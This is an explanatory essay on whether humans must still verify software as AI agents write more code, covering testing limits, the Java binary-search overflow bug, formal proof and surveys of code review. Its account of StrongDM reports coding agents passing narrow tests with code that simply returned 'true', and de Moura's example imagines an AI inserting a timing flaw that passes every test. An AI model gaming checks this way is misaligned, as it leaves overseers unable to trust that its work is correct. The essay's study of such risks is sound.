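# AI and software verification: do engineers still need to establish that software works as intended?

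## What does it take to establish that software works?

Software verification is the work of establishing that a program does what it should. For most of the history of computing, people both wrote the code and checked it. A developer tried out new code, a colleague read it, and sometimes a separate tester tried to break it. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with little supervision, now produce a growing share of the world's software. AI systems also write tests, review code and construct mathematical proofs about it, so they could in principle take over the checking too. Many engineers and economists expect verification to remain a human job, but they mean different things by this. Some hold that a human must read the code, some that a human must judge the evidence that it works, and others that people will always have to state what they want or answer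 for failures.

A small program is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Binary search looks up a value in a list that is already in ascending order, roughly as a reader finds a name in a paper telephone directory:

1. Mark the first position of the list as `low` and the last as `high`.
2. Go to the midpoint, `(low + high) / 2`, rounding down.
3. If the value there is the right one, report its position. If it is too small, move `low` to just above the midpoint; if it is too large, move `high` to just below.
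4. Return to step 2, unless `low` has passed `high`, in which case the value is not in the list.

A specification is a statement of what a program must do, in ordinary language or a machine-readable formal language. A specification for binary search might require the program to take a list in ascending order and a value, and return a position of that value, or a negative number if it is absent. The code written to meet the specification is the implementation. Verification, strictly, means establishing that the implementation meets the specification. Validation means establishing that the specification, and the program built to it, are what the users need. A program can pass one and fail the other. If the list consists of three copies of the value, the steps above return the position of the middle one, which the specification allows. The program could therefore be verified but still fail validation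 if users needed the position of the first copy.

Regulators rely on this distinction. *General Principles of Software Validation*, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical device software, lists testing, code inspection and various analyses as kinds of verification. For validation, the agency wants objective evidence that the specifications fit what users need and intend.

Testing, the most common kind of verification, means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with what they should be. The test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. For binary search, an easy oracle is to check whether the value is at the reported position. Many programs have no such easy check, and *Software Specifications*, a chapter of a textbook on testing, describes designing an oracle as mainly a matter of choosing a specification to test against. In code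 review, a person or an AI inspects a proposed change before it joins the main code. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a formal specification for every input the specification covers. People have written such proofs on paper, but most now use software. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, mechanically checks a proof that a person or an AI writes in it. An automatic verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, turns annotated code into logical statements that must be proved and passes them to automatic solvers.

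### Why tests cannot cover everything

*Software Testing* in SWEBOK, the field's professional guide, defines testing as work on a finite set of cases from a domain that is usually infinite. Even a finite domain is usually far too large to test completely. For example, a function might take two 64-bit integers, the ordinary whole numbers of a current computer. Each can have 2^64 values, so there are 2^128 possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A trillion computers, each running a billion tests a second, would need nearly eleven billion years to try them all.

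In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to test every input to a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There were 2^54 cases, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...", a remark programmers have repeated ever since.

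People who repeat Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence tend to leave out its context. Dijkstra was writing about a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box, and his remedy was to open the box and reason about its structure. The remark also does not hold for very small domains. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing every input of a function proves it correct, and a function of a single byte has only 256 inputs. Testing every input is impractical for large programs, and their size adds another difficulty. Dijkstra reckoned that if each of N components has a probability p of being right, the whole program has a probability of about p^N of being right. With a thousand components at 99.9 per cent each, that is 37 per cent.

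A failing test, by contrast, is conclusive. Meyer's *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* presents six successive versions of binary search, the first five of them wrong. Lists of one or two elements were enough to show that the first four were wrong. One version never stopped running, and another reported the value at position 3 of a two-element list. The fifth version had a fault that no short list would have revealed.

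### The midpoint bug

That fault was in the midpoint, which Meyer's program computed as in step 2 above. The formula is correct in ordinary arithmetic. But Java, like many languages, has a standard integer of 32 bits, which can hold no number larger than 2,147,483,647. When a sum exceeds that limit, the stored result wraps round to a negative number without warning, which programmers call overflow. Half of a negative number is still negative, so the computed midpoint is not a valid position in the list.

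A user reported the problem to Java's maintainers in May 2004. The bug record, OpenJDK (2004), includes a short program that makes a list of 1.1 billion bytes, all zero except for a 1 at the very end, and then searches for the 1. Programmers count positions from zero, so the right answer was 1,099,999,999. The program crashed on position −1,064,671,149 instead. Anyone can follow the arithmetic by hand, with `high` staying at 1,099,999,999 throughout:

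| Round | `low` | `low + high` | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,099,999,999 | 549,999,999 |
| 2 | 550,000,000 | 1,649,999,999 | 824,999,999 |
| 3 | 825,000,000 | 1,924,999,999 | 962,499,999 |
| 4 | 962,500,000 | 2,062,499,999 | 1,031,249,999 |
| 5 | 1,031,250,000 | 2,131,249,999 | 1,065,624,999 |
| 6 | 1,065,625,000 | 2,165,624,999, stored as −2,129,342,297 | −1,064,671,149 |

Even a list this long does not always cause the crash. If its 1.1 billion values were all different, only a search for one of the last 34,375,000 (one in 32) would cause an overflow. No search would cause one in a list of up to 2^30 elements (about 1.07 billion).

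Joshua Bloch, who had written the Java code, made the bug widely known in June 2006, when he was working at Google. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) estimated that the bug had been in Java's library for "nine years or so" before it broke someone's program. He found the same error in *Programming Pearls*, the 1986 textbook in which Jon Bentley had proved binary search correct and then tested it. That same month, a programmer with a Red Hat address ran the 1.1-billion-byte search on GNU Classpath, a separate Java library, and got exactly the same negative number (green, 2006, *Arrays.binarySearch broken for large arrays*).

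A test runs the real program on a real machine, so the tester need not assume anything about how the machine stores integers. Given the right input, a test exposes this bug at once, but the difficulty was thinking of that input. Bloch calls a list long enough to trigger it inconceivable in the 1980s, and even in 2004 the user had to allow Java 1,200 megabytes of memory for it. Java's maintainers have since added a test, *BigBinarySearch.java*, for lists of more than 2^30 elements. They wrote it after the bug was reported in 2004, and the file includes the bug report's number.

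A reviewer reads the general formula rather than a sample of its results, and so could have caught the error without a large list. Readers probably missed it because they read the line as mathematics. Bentley himself explained the line, in a passage Bloch quotes, as setting the midpoint to the average of the two bounds, rounded down. Bloch had attended Bentley's lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, where most of the new doctoral students wrote a faulty binary search when asked for one, yet he later wrote the faulty line himself. Now that the bug is famous, a reviewer who has heard of it can spot it in seconds, but this relies mostly on memory and is weak evidence that review works as a method.

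Bentley's proof covered lists of every length, but its reasoning, though sound, rested on the tacit and false premise that the program's integers were unbounded. In *Programming pearls*, the 1983 magazine column that dealt with the same example, Bentley called the proof unfinished by some standards and asked, in a passage that Meyer quotes, how one would show the program free of "word overflow". Dijkstra had already said that anyone who proves a program correct should state at the outset which properties of arithmetic the proof relies on. For a small program of his own, which computed the remainder on dividing a number a, the requirement was exact integer arithmetic from 0 to 2a. A similar line in Bentley's proof, requiring exact arithmetic up to twice the highest position, would have made the limit explicit.

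In current tools, that assumption is a setting. Users of OpenJML, a verifier for Java, can have integers wrap round silently, have them wrap round with an error for each possible overflow, or treat them as unbounded. By default, OpenJML reports possible overflows in the code but interprets the specification as ordinary mathematics, so it flags the midpoint line. Gobra, a verifier for Go, checks for overflow only if the user asks, according to its manual page *Overflow Checking*. With the checks on, Gobra rejects the line for a sufficiently long list. For a list of about two billion elements, the result depends on whether the user has set integers to 32 or 64 bits. A report that someone has proved a program correct is therefore incomplete unless it states the assumptions about the machine.

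The usual repair is to compute `low + (high - low) / 2`, which gives the same midpoint and never exceeds `high`. The fix that Bloch's article first offered for C could itself overflow, and the C standard does not guarantee the result when that happens. He corrected it in February 2008 after an engineer at Nokia pointed this out. Alternatively, the specification could limit lists to 2^30 elements, which would make the old code correct without changing it. Whether users would accept that limit is a question of validation, which no test or proof of the code can answer.

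### What no procedure can decide

No tool can take any program and any specification and always determine correctly whether the program meets the specification. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. The result is limited to properties of a program's behaviour, since a question about its text, such as whether it contains a loop, is easy to settle by reading it.

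The theorem rests on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Suppose someone had a checker that could always determine whether a program performs binary search correctly. For any program P and input x, they could build a new program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then performs a correct binary search. The new program is correct exactly when P stops on x, because otherwise the search never begins. Checking it would therefore determine whether P stops, which Turing showed no procedure can do in every case.

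Rice's theorem applies to AI systems because they are programs. A person working by a fixed method also follows a procedure, and nobody has shown that human insight can reliably settle the cases that no procedure can. The theorem doesn't support the view that verification must remain a human task, because it doesn't show that people can decide cases that machines cannot.

Rice's theorem still leaves a great deal of room for checking. Rice added that special methods will exist for particular functions, and an engineer needs a verdict only on the program at hand, not on every possible program. A tool may return "don't know" when it can't decide. A team can also require authors to submit a proof with their code, which leaves the hard part, finding the proof, to them. For example, AutoProof, a verifier developed at ETH Zurich, uses annotations in the code to prove that Meyer's sixth version of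 binary search is correct.

In practice, developers have done most of the checking, by testing their own code and reviewing one another's, and some organisations also employ separate testers. Proof engineers, who write formal specifications and machine-checked proofs, have always been rare. Bentley complained in his column that automated verification, promised in the late 1960s, was still little more than talk. Users have also found bugs, usually without meaning to. For example, the midpoint bug was discovered because a user had a very long list.

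## Why might checking stay human when writing code does not?

Practitioners disagree about whether AI will take over the checking of code as it has taken over much of the writing. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed blog posts and Reddit threads in which some developers call human review the new bottleneck and others call it unnecessary. The case for checking to stay human has five premises, though few writers rely on all of them:

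1. Cheaper code means more code to check.
2. Checking does not get cheaper at the same rate as writing.
3. Only people know what they want a program to do.
4. A checker must be independent of whoever wrote the code.
5. Someone must answer for failures.

If code becomes plentiful while checking stays expensive, checking becomes scarce. That alone does not make it human work, since a company short of checking could buy more of it from machines. The software engineer Congdon wrote in December 2025 that the cost of reviewing code was falling too, only more slowly than the cost of writing it, and that tests were among the first tasks he felt comfortable delegating to AI. The reasons for keeping people involved have to come from what people want, from independence and from responsibility. They support four different claims:

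- People must read the code. This needs the most support: that no AI is independent enough of the AI that wrote the code, and that no test or proof can stand in for reading.
- People must judge the evidence that the software works. This follows if whoever answers for the software needs their own grounds for relying on it.
- People must state what is wanted. This follows directly if only they know it.
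- People must answer for failures. This follows if someone must answer and an AI system cannot.

Reading code, stating what it should do, judging its test results and being responsible for its failures are separate roles, and a person can have one without the others. Programmers almost never read the machine code that a compiler makes from their programs, but they still state what they want and are responsible for the result. A tester can judge whether a set of results is convincing without reading any of the program. A company can be liable for software whose test results none of its staff has looked at. A customer who knows exactly what a website should do need not be responsible when it fails.

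People often cite independence as a reason to have a human checker. Suppose one change in ten contains a fault and the checker misses one fault in ten. If the misses are unrelated to the causes of the faults, one change in a hundred is released with a fault. If the checker shares the misunderstandings that caused the faults, it may miss them all, and one change in ten is released with a fault. Two copies of the same AI model plausibly share many misunderstandings, and using different models does not solve the problem by itself. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that even the combined reviews of different models matched only 56.7 per cent of a set of planted errors. That figure does not show that people would have done better, and people share misunderstandings too, as the midpoint bug showed.

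Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. He proposes combining different kinds of evidence, which for a risky change might include static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it), tests from both people and AI, review by the code's owner and a trial release. On this view, using a human reader is one of several ways to get a checker whose mistakes differ from the writer's.

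Checking may stay human because responsibility is harder to spread across tools than writing code is. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that dropping human review inverts how people assign responsibility for what software does, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends having a named person decide whether to accept a change. That person is then accountable, but may not have evaluated the change. The same paper also warns that people will accept changes uncritically unless checking them takes less effort.

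### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose engineers spend 5 hours writing a change to a program, 3 hours checking it, and 2 hours deciding what it should do and whether to release it. These invented numbers illustrate how the balance of work shifts as AI speeds up one part after another.

| | Writing | Checking | Deciding | Total | Checking's share | Deciding's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
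| At the start | 5 h | 3 h | 2 h | 10 h | 30% | 20% |
| Writing ten times faster | 0.5 h | 3 h | 2 h | 5.5 h | 55% | 36% |
| Checking ten times faster too | 0.5 h | 0.3 h | 2 h | 2.8 h | 11% | 71% |

Making the writing ten times faster makes the whole job only 1.8 times faster. Even if writing took no time, 5 hours would remain, so the whole job could never be more than twice as fast. Computer designers call this limit Amdahl's law. An engineer who does all three parts in a 40-hour week would finish about 7 changes instead of 4, and would spend almost 22 hours checking instead of 12. Once checking speeds up as well, the engineer finishes about 14 changes and spends nearly 29 hours deciding.

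The table uses the same checking time for AI-written code as for human-written code. Checking AI-written code may take longer, because the reviewer has to work out from scratch code that nobody on the team has thought through. The maintainers of the OCaml programming language rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated change partly because they found such code more taxing to review than human code, according to *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, 2026). If checking rose from 3 hours to 7.5 in the example, the change would take 10 hours in total, the same as when a person wrote the code.

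AI can also take over part of the work of deciding what software should do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study at BMW in which AI turned written requests into test scenarios in under five minutes, and practitioners reported that this often saved a full working day per feature. Someone still had to confirm that the scenarios described what the system should do.

Field data show the same pattern. Bhati reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It found that autonomous agents raised commits (saved changes) by 180 per cent, but projects by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Something after the code was written evidently held work back. The figures don't show whether this was slow checking, slow decisions or a lack of demand for more releases.

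### A model with people as the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the bottleneck into a model of the whole economy. In its simplest version, every task has two costs:

- cost to automate = *i* / *K*
- cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *i* is how hard the task is to automate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI. In the formula for verifying, *w* is an expert's wage and *S* is the expert's stock of experience. The feedback time *t* is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for an investment in a start-up. The economists count this waiting time as a cost because someone is exposed to any undetected error during it.

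A firm hands a task to AI when automating it costs less than the human wage. It can afford to verify the result when verifying costs less than its safety budget. Catalini and colleagues place tasks that pass both tests in the "safe industrial zone". Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall in the "runaway risk zone", where competition pushes firms to use AI without checking its work. The remaining tasks stay with people because automating them costs too much, whether or not the firm could afford to verify the results.

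As *K* grows, the cost to automate falls towards zero for every task, but the cost to verify stays the same because *K* does not appear in its formula. By that formula, a firm can afford to verify only tasks whose feedback time is below *B* × *S* / *w*, so halving the checkers' experience halves the longest feedback time they can cover. The economists expect experience to shrink, because people gain it by doing the routine work that AI takes over. Hiring better experts doesn't always solve the problem. An expert with four times the experience but eight times the wage makes each check cost twice as much.

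The midpoint bug took about nine years to break anyone's program. A test on a long enough list would have cut that feedback time to the test's running time, without anyone becoming more experienced. The feedback time in the formula therefore depends on the available tools, and machines can shorten it. Catalini and colleagues agree, and include better monitoring among their remedies.

In the paper's model, however, such a test does not count as verification. Once a check can be measured, the model classes it as execution, which is work that AI can do. The paper's own example is passing a unit test (a test of one small piece of code). The model cannot show that checking will stay human, because it defines "verification" as whatever checking is left for people. It does show that if some checking can never be measured, that checking will limit how much AI output anyone can safely use. How much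 of the checking in software is like this is an empirical question.

The economists do consider AI checking AI. In their model, verification costs no more than a machine charges for it, so this cost too falls as computing power grows. They then add a penalty for errors that writer and checker share, which multiplies the rate at which the behaviour of AI systems drifts from what people intend. The paper's warning about AI-led verification depends on the size of this penalty, which the economists assume is much greater than one but nobody has measured. The pressure to drift is proportional to the penalty times the gap between the share of tasks that AI can cheaply do and the share that firms can affordably verify. AI checkers that halved the gap would therefore increase that pressure only if the penalty exceeded two.

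Catalini and colleagues also make an exception for tasks whose results are far easier to check than to produce or fully understand, such as mathematical proofs. If engineers could settle more questions about software by proof, checking would be less of a bottleneck.

### When proof is worth its cost

Cost has been the main obstacle to proving software correct. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that for most systems, the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of using proofs to eliminate them. Proof was rarely worthwhile when it could take half a person-day per line of code, as it did for the operating-system kernel seL4.

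Kleppmann, a computer scientist, adds that bugs are a negative externality, because users, not developers, bear their cost. Suppose a proof would cost $200,000 and prevent bugs with an expected cost of $500,000, of which the developer bears a fifth. The proof would save $300,000 overall, but the developer would not pay for it, because it would cost them $200,000 to avoid a loss of $100,000. If AI cut the cost of the proof to $50,000, the developer would gain from it too.

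Cheaper proof therefore brings developers' interests closer to those of users, but it doesn't remove the difference. A developer who bore only a twentieth of the loss, or $25,000, would still decline the $50,000 proof. Making developers pay for more of the harm would change that decision even if the price of proof stayed the same. The same reasoning applies to tests and reviews. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, the verification budget also rises with the share of the harm borne by whoever deploys the software.

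### What the engineer would still do

Osmani, a software engineer who writes about AI-assisted programming, would keep the most work for people. He wants whoever submits a change to attach evidence that it works, such as test results or screenshots, and reviewers to concentrate on risk and intent. He argues partly from the error rates of current AI, for example that about 45 per cent of AI-generated code has security flaws. This part of his argument will weaken if the code improves.

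Osmani's argument from understanding does not depend on how often AI makes mistakes. If the author of a change cannot explain why it works, an engineer called at night to repair it will struggle, and a team that has not read the code has no shared knowledge to rely on. Only an agent that could also be trusted to make the repair would solve this problem. Osmani still does not insist that people read everything, and he accepts that developers working alone read only key parts and rely on tests. But he requires a person to review possible attacks wherever code handles logins, payments or secrets. He is firm that a person must judge the evidence and take responsibility.

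De Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that proof should replace inspection because reading code has already failed as a defence. The Heartbleed bug survived two years of code review in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. He imagines an AI rewriting an encryption library so that it passes every test but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which lets an attacker work out the key by timing the code. Testers and reviewers could easily miss the flaw, but an attempt to prove that the running time does not depend on the key would fail at once.

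His proposal also meets the demand for independence without a human reader. A proof kernel of a few thousand lines checks every step. Other programmers write their own versions of the kernel as a cross-check, and no AI vendor controls it. The AI that writes the code and the proof therefore does not need to be reliable.

De Moura thinks specification is the work that remains for engineers, and he expects it to become the core of their discipline. The proof about timing catches the flaw only if someone has thought to require constant timing. As a shortcut, he suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and having the AI prove that its fast version does the same thing. For binary search, the slow program could check every element in order from the start of the list. To be proved equivalent, the fast version would have to return the first copy of a repeated value, even if no one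 meant to require that.

In an experiment de Moura describes, the AI model Claude translated the widely used compression library zlib into Lean and proved, with little human guidance, that compressing and then decompressing data always returns the original, for data below one gigabyte. But that theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that left its data unchanged, so someone has to separately require that the output be smaller or follow the zlib format. De Moura writes that a proof cannot be gamed, but this is true only if the specification covers enough of what the software should do. He acknowledges that specifications raise the question of who decides what "correct" means, and concludes that the engineer's role will change but not shrink.

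Kleppmann goes further and concludes that people could skip reviewing AI-written code. If an AI invents a bad proof, the proof checker rejects it and the AI has to try again, so its mistakes cause delays but don't make the code incorrect. Developers would then ignore the code as they now ignore a compiler's output. The comparison is only partly right, because a compiler has to preserve everything a program prescribes, while a formal specification usually leaves the AI to decide much else, such as speed or what the program records about its users. Skipping review is therefore safe only for the properties that the specification covers.

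Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification. He thinks AI could help there too by translating between formal and ordinary language, and he calls the risk of losing meaning in translation manageable. Congdon largely agrees with him but is less comfortable with this step, because a person reviewing an AI-written specification adds nothing unless they know the proof system well enough to find gaps in the specification.

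One team at StrongDM, a security software company, did not wait for proof before it stopped reading code. Its rules, set when it formed in July 2025, barred people from writing or reviewing code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the team's agents soon found they could pass narrow tests with code that simply returned "true". This is specification gaming, which means passing a check without achieving what the check was meant to establish. The team responded by hiding many of its scenarios from the coding agents. Each scenario describes something a user would do from start to finish, and an AI judge estimates what fraction of the observed runs would satisfy the user.

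People at StrongDM still direct the work through specifications and scenarios, but they no longer read the code and have given up much of the case-by-case judging. McCarthy gives no figures on how many faults got through, so his account shows that a team can work this way but not how safely. He suggests a cost of at least $1,000 a day per engineer in AI usage. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, puts that at about $20,000 a month and doubts that the method would be worth it at that price. Still, a company can buy more computing far faster than it can train more reviewers, which directly challenges the premise that checking cannot keep up with writing.

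### If whatever can be checked gets automated

Some expect AI to take over the whole job, and their best general argument concerns how AI learns. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores each one, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, infers that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He calls this verifier's law and gives five conditions:

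1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The score closely tracks real quality.
5. The score ranks solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

Karpathy makes much the same argument in *Verifiability*, where he says AI automates what people can verify, whereas older software automated what they could specify.

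As evidence, Wei points out that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past decade met the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks. He also notes that a benchmark that didn't meet the conditions would have struggled to become popular. His sample therefore includes few cases that could count against the law, so the law is better read as a well-reasoned prediction than as an established pattern.

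For verification itself, what the law predicts depends on how easily someone can check the checker's answer. A bug report is easy to check if it comes with an input that triggers the bug, as the midpoint report did. A proof is even easier to check, because a proof kernel accepts or rejects it mechanically. If the law holds, AI should become very good at finding bugs and writing proofs, which are large parts of what engineers now call verification.

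A reviewer's verdict that a change has no bugs can't be confirmed quickly, and a mistake may take years to surface. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, as an examiner does with an answer key. For code review, they can plant known errors in programs and score the reviewer on how many it finds. That makes training possible, but only on errors that somebody thought to plant, and before 2004 hardly anyone would have planted an overflow in binary search.

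Wei gives Instagram as an example of software that takes years to write but any layperson can quickly check. A layperson can see whether photographs appear, but not whether the site leaks passwords or will fail under a million visitors. In *Verifiability is the Limit* (2025), Keles suggests that this difference is why AI succeeded early with user interfaces and more slowly with servers. People can verify an interface almost by looking at it, while testing a server takes prepared inputs and expected results. Keles argues that people can move verification to a higher level but cannot hand it over to AI, because tests written by an AI mean nothing until someone confirms that they match the intent.

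Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) make the fullest case for complete automation in *How to fully automate software engineering*. They founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, and they attribute the weaknesses of current agents to training tasks that are too narrow. They argue that models trained in environments as varied as a real job would acquire general skills and could then learn from their own successes and failures at work, as people do. In their view, AI would eventually take over planning, testing and oversight as well as coding.

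Erdil and colleagues concede that grading is the hard part. A test suite can score a finished change, but it is much harder to score whether an agent understood a customer who had no full specification in mind, or whether its code will be easy to maintain. For this reason they think software engineering may be among the first white-collar jobs to be partly automated and among the last to be fully automated. In the meantime, they expect engineers to spend more of their time defining what an application should do, planning and testing.

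Knowing what a customer wants doesn't meet the first of Wei's conditions, because there is no answer everyone agrees on. In November 2025, Keles doubted that any two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system. An AI could still learn to predict what a particular customer would accept, perhaps better than the customer could explain it. But its training would need to use that customer's reactions as the score, and those would arrive slowly and change as the customer saw what was possible.

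## What do software teams do now?

In late 2026, most software teams still have people check AI-written code. But changes often arrive faster than reviewers can read them closely, so reviewers approve many without comment, and a few teams have stopped reading code altogether. The evidence comes from surveys and from repositories, which store code along with a timestamped record of every change, comment and approval.

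### What developers report

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). Of the respondents, 47 per cent said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45 per cent said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

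The 47 per cent may still have kept people in the process. In the same survey, 82 per cent said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it into the main code. But the depth of review varied. Of the respondents, 58 per cent said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11 per cent mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

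LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells tools for verifying code. Of those surveyed, 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, yet only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because few engineers would fully trust a colleague's code either. Developers also usually commit a change before they send it for review, so a reviewer may still check code that the developer did not.

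The sponsors of these surveys have an interest in the results. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the LeadDev survey, which identified review as the bottleneck. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that Undo, which sells tools for tracing the causes of failures, commissioned a survey that identified the bottleneck as debugging, understanding and maintaining code. This can happen without anyone falsifying data, because the choice of questions limits the possible answers. The LeadDev sample is also small enough that, even if it were random, its percentages could be off by about five points either way.

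Developers may also misjudge their own work. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers in Atlassian's annual survey who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 per cent to 26 per cent in one year. The tools did not get worse, so perhaps developers had overestimated the savings at first, or the extra code had begun to take up their time elsewhere. Either way, one year's answers are a poor measure of how much time AI saves.

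*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, of 2,590 developers at one multinational software company, conducted in July and August 2026 after interviews with 24 developers. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, but many of the findings reflect badly on such tools. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56 per cent of respondents and easier for 22 per cent. Some 47 per cent said they encountered changes that were too large at least half the time. About a third said that, at least half the time, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Only 9 per cent of the people invited took part, and those struggling with reviews may have been more likely to respond.

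### Is review the bottleneck?

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering work, to compare how firms' figures changed after they adopted coding agents with how they changed over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted them. In the August version, which covers 718 firms, agents raised the lines of code written by 30 per cent and the number of code changes submitted for review by 23 per cent. The number of finished tasks did not increase significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

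The economists updated the paper in November with data from 655 firms up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the new estimates. Submitted changes rose by 35.7 per cent, but finished tasks rose by only 13.7 per cent, a result of borderline significance. Changes waited 59.9 per cent longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5 per cent longer. The economists estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 per cent, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4 per cent.

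Hiring would not quickly fix this, because people who already knew the code did 82.8 per cent of the reviews. If review continues at its present pace, software output in the economists' simulation rises 57.8 per cent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises 341.4 per cent. These are projections, but they show how much money a firm might expect to gain by loosening its checks. Woodruff points out that a firm can shorten review times either by helping people understand changes faster or by letting more changes through unread, and that both look the same on a dashboard.

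AI reviewers have not yet removed the bottleneck. In the November data, 79.1 per cent of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review struggled slightly more with the volume of changes than those who did not. Overloaded reviewers probably turn to AI for help, so this does not show that the tools add to the load. Most users thought AI had made their reviews both faster and better. Both findings can be true if the growth in the number of changes outweighed the time saved on each.

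Some delays after coding have causes other than checking. The study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found far more coding activity but only 30 per cent more releases, also looked at four app stores. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that new apps became more common after early 2025, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. A lack of users seems to have limited many of those apps. The researchers did not estimate how fully autonomous agents affect releases, because such agents cannot release software directly.

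Some of the earlier problems have eased. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other companies, analysed more than 22 million runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that the success rate of runs on the main code had recovered from a five-year low, and that teams repaired failures sooner. Most teams were still not shipping any faster. On a typical day, 40 per cent more runs were active on unmerged work than at the start of the year, so teams were starting more work than they finished. CircleCI has a commercial interest in these checks, but its figures come from records of actual runs, unlike those in the surveys.

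### How closely people still read

A slower review queue could mean that people are reading carefully or that they are not getting round to it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of a single company, shows some of both. It followed 802 developers and 196,212 changes at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The firm reached it in the tenth month, by which time AI was writing about 90 per cent of changes.

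The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Over the same period, AI review spread from 19 to 84 per cent of changes. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 changes the firm used to make:

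| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore doing more reviews with comments than before. But changes that no person had reviewed increased ninefold, and approvals without comments nearly tripled. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. If the average change grew as much as the median, each reviewer had about three and a half times as much code to review.

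Silent approval is also becoming more common elsewhere. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged changes in 261 repositories and found that 62 per cent of approvals contained no words. In the same repositories, the share had risen by 8.5 percentage points since 2022, after staying flat between 2019 and 2022. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on what they approve, so it benefits if silent approvals look like a problem. A reviewer may read a change properly and have nothing to say. In 509 cases the approval came faster than anyone could have read the change, but that is a small number for a sample of this size.

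The Harvard data seem to show the reverse, as comments per change rose by 38.6 per cent after firms adopted agents. AI reviewers may have written some of the extra comments, although people still wrote most of them. Woodruff acknowledges that firms that pay for a service like Jellyfish may be more disciplined than average. The firm with the doubling target had also given its engineers a strong reason to approve quickly. Earlier that week, Woodruff had argued that most teams using AI approve changes with little scrutiny, but he withdrew the claim when he read the new figures.

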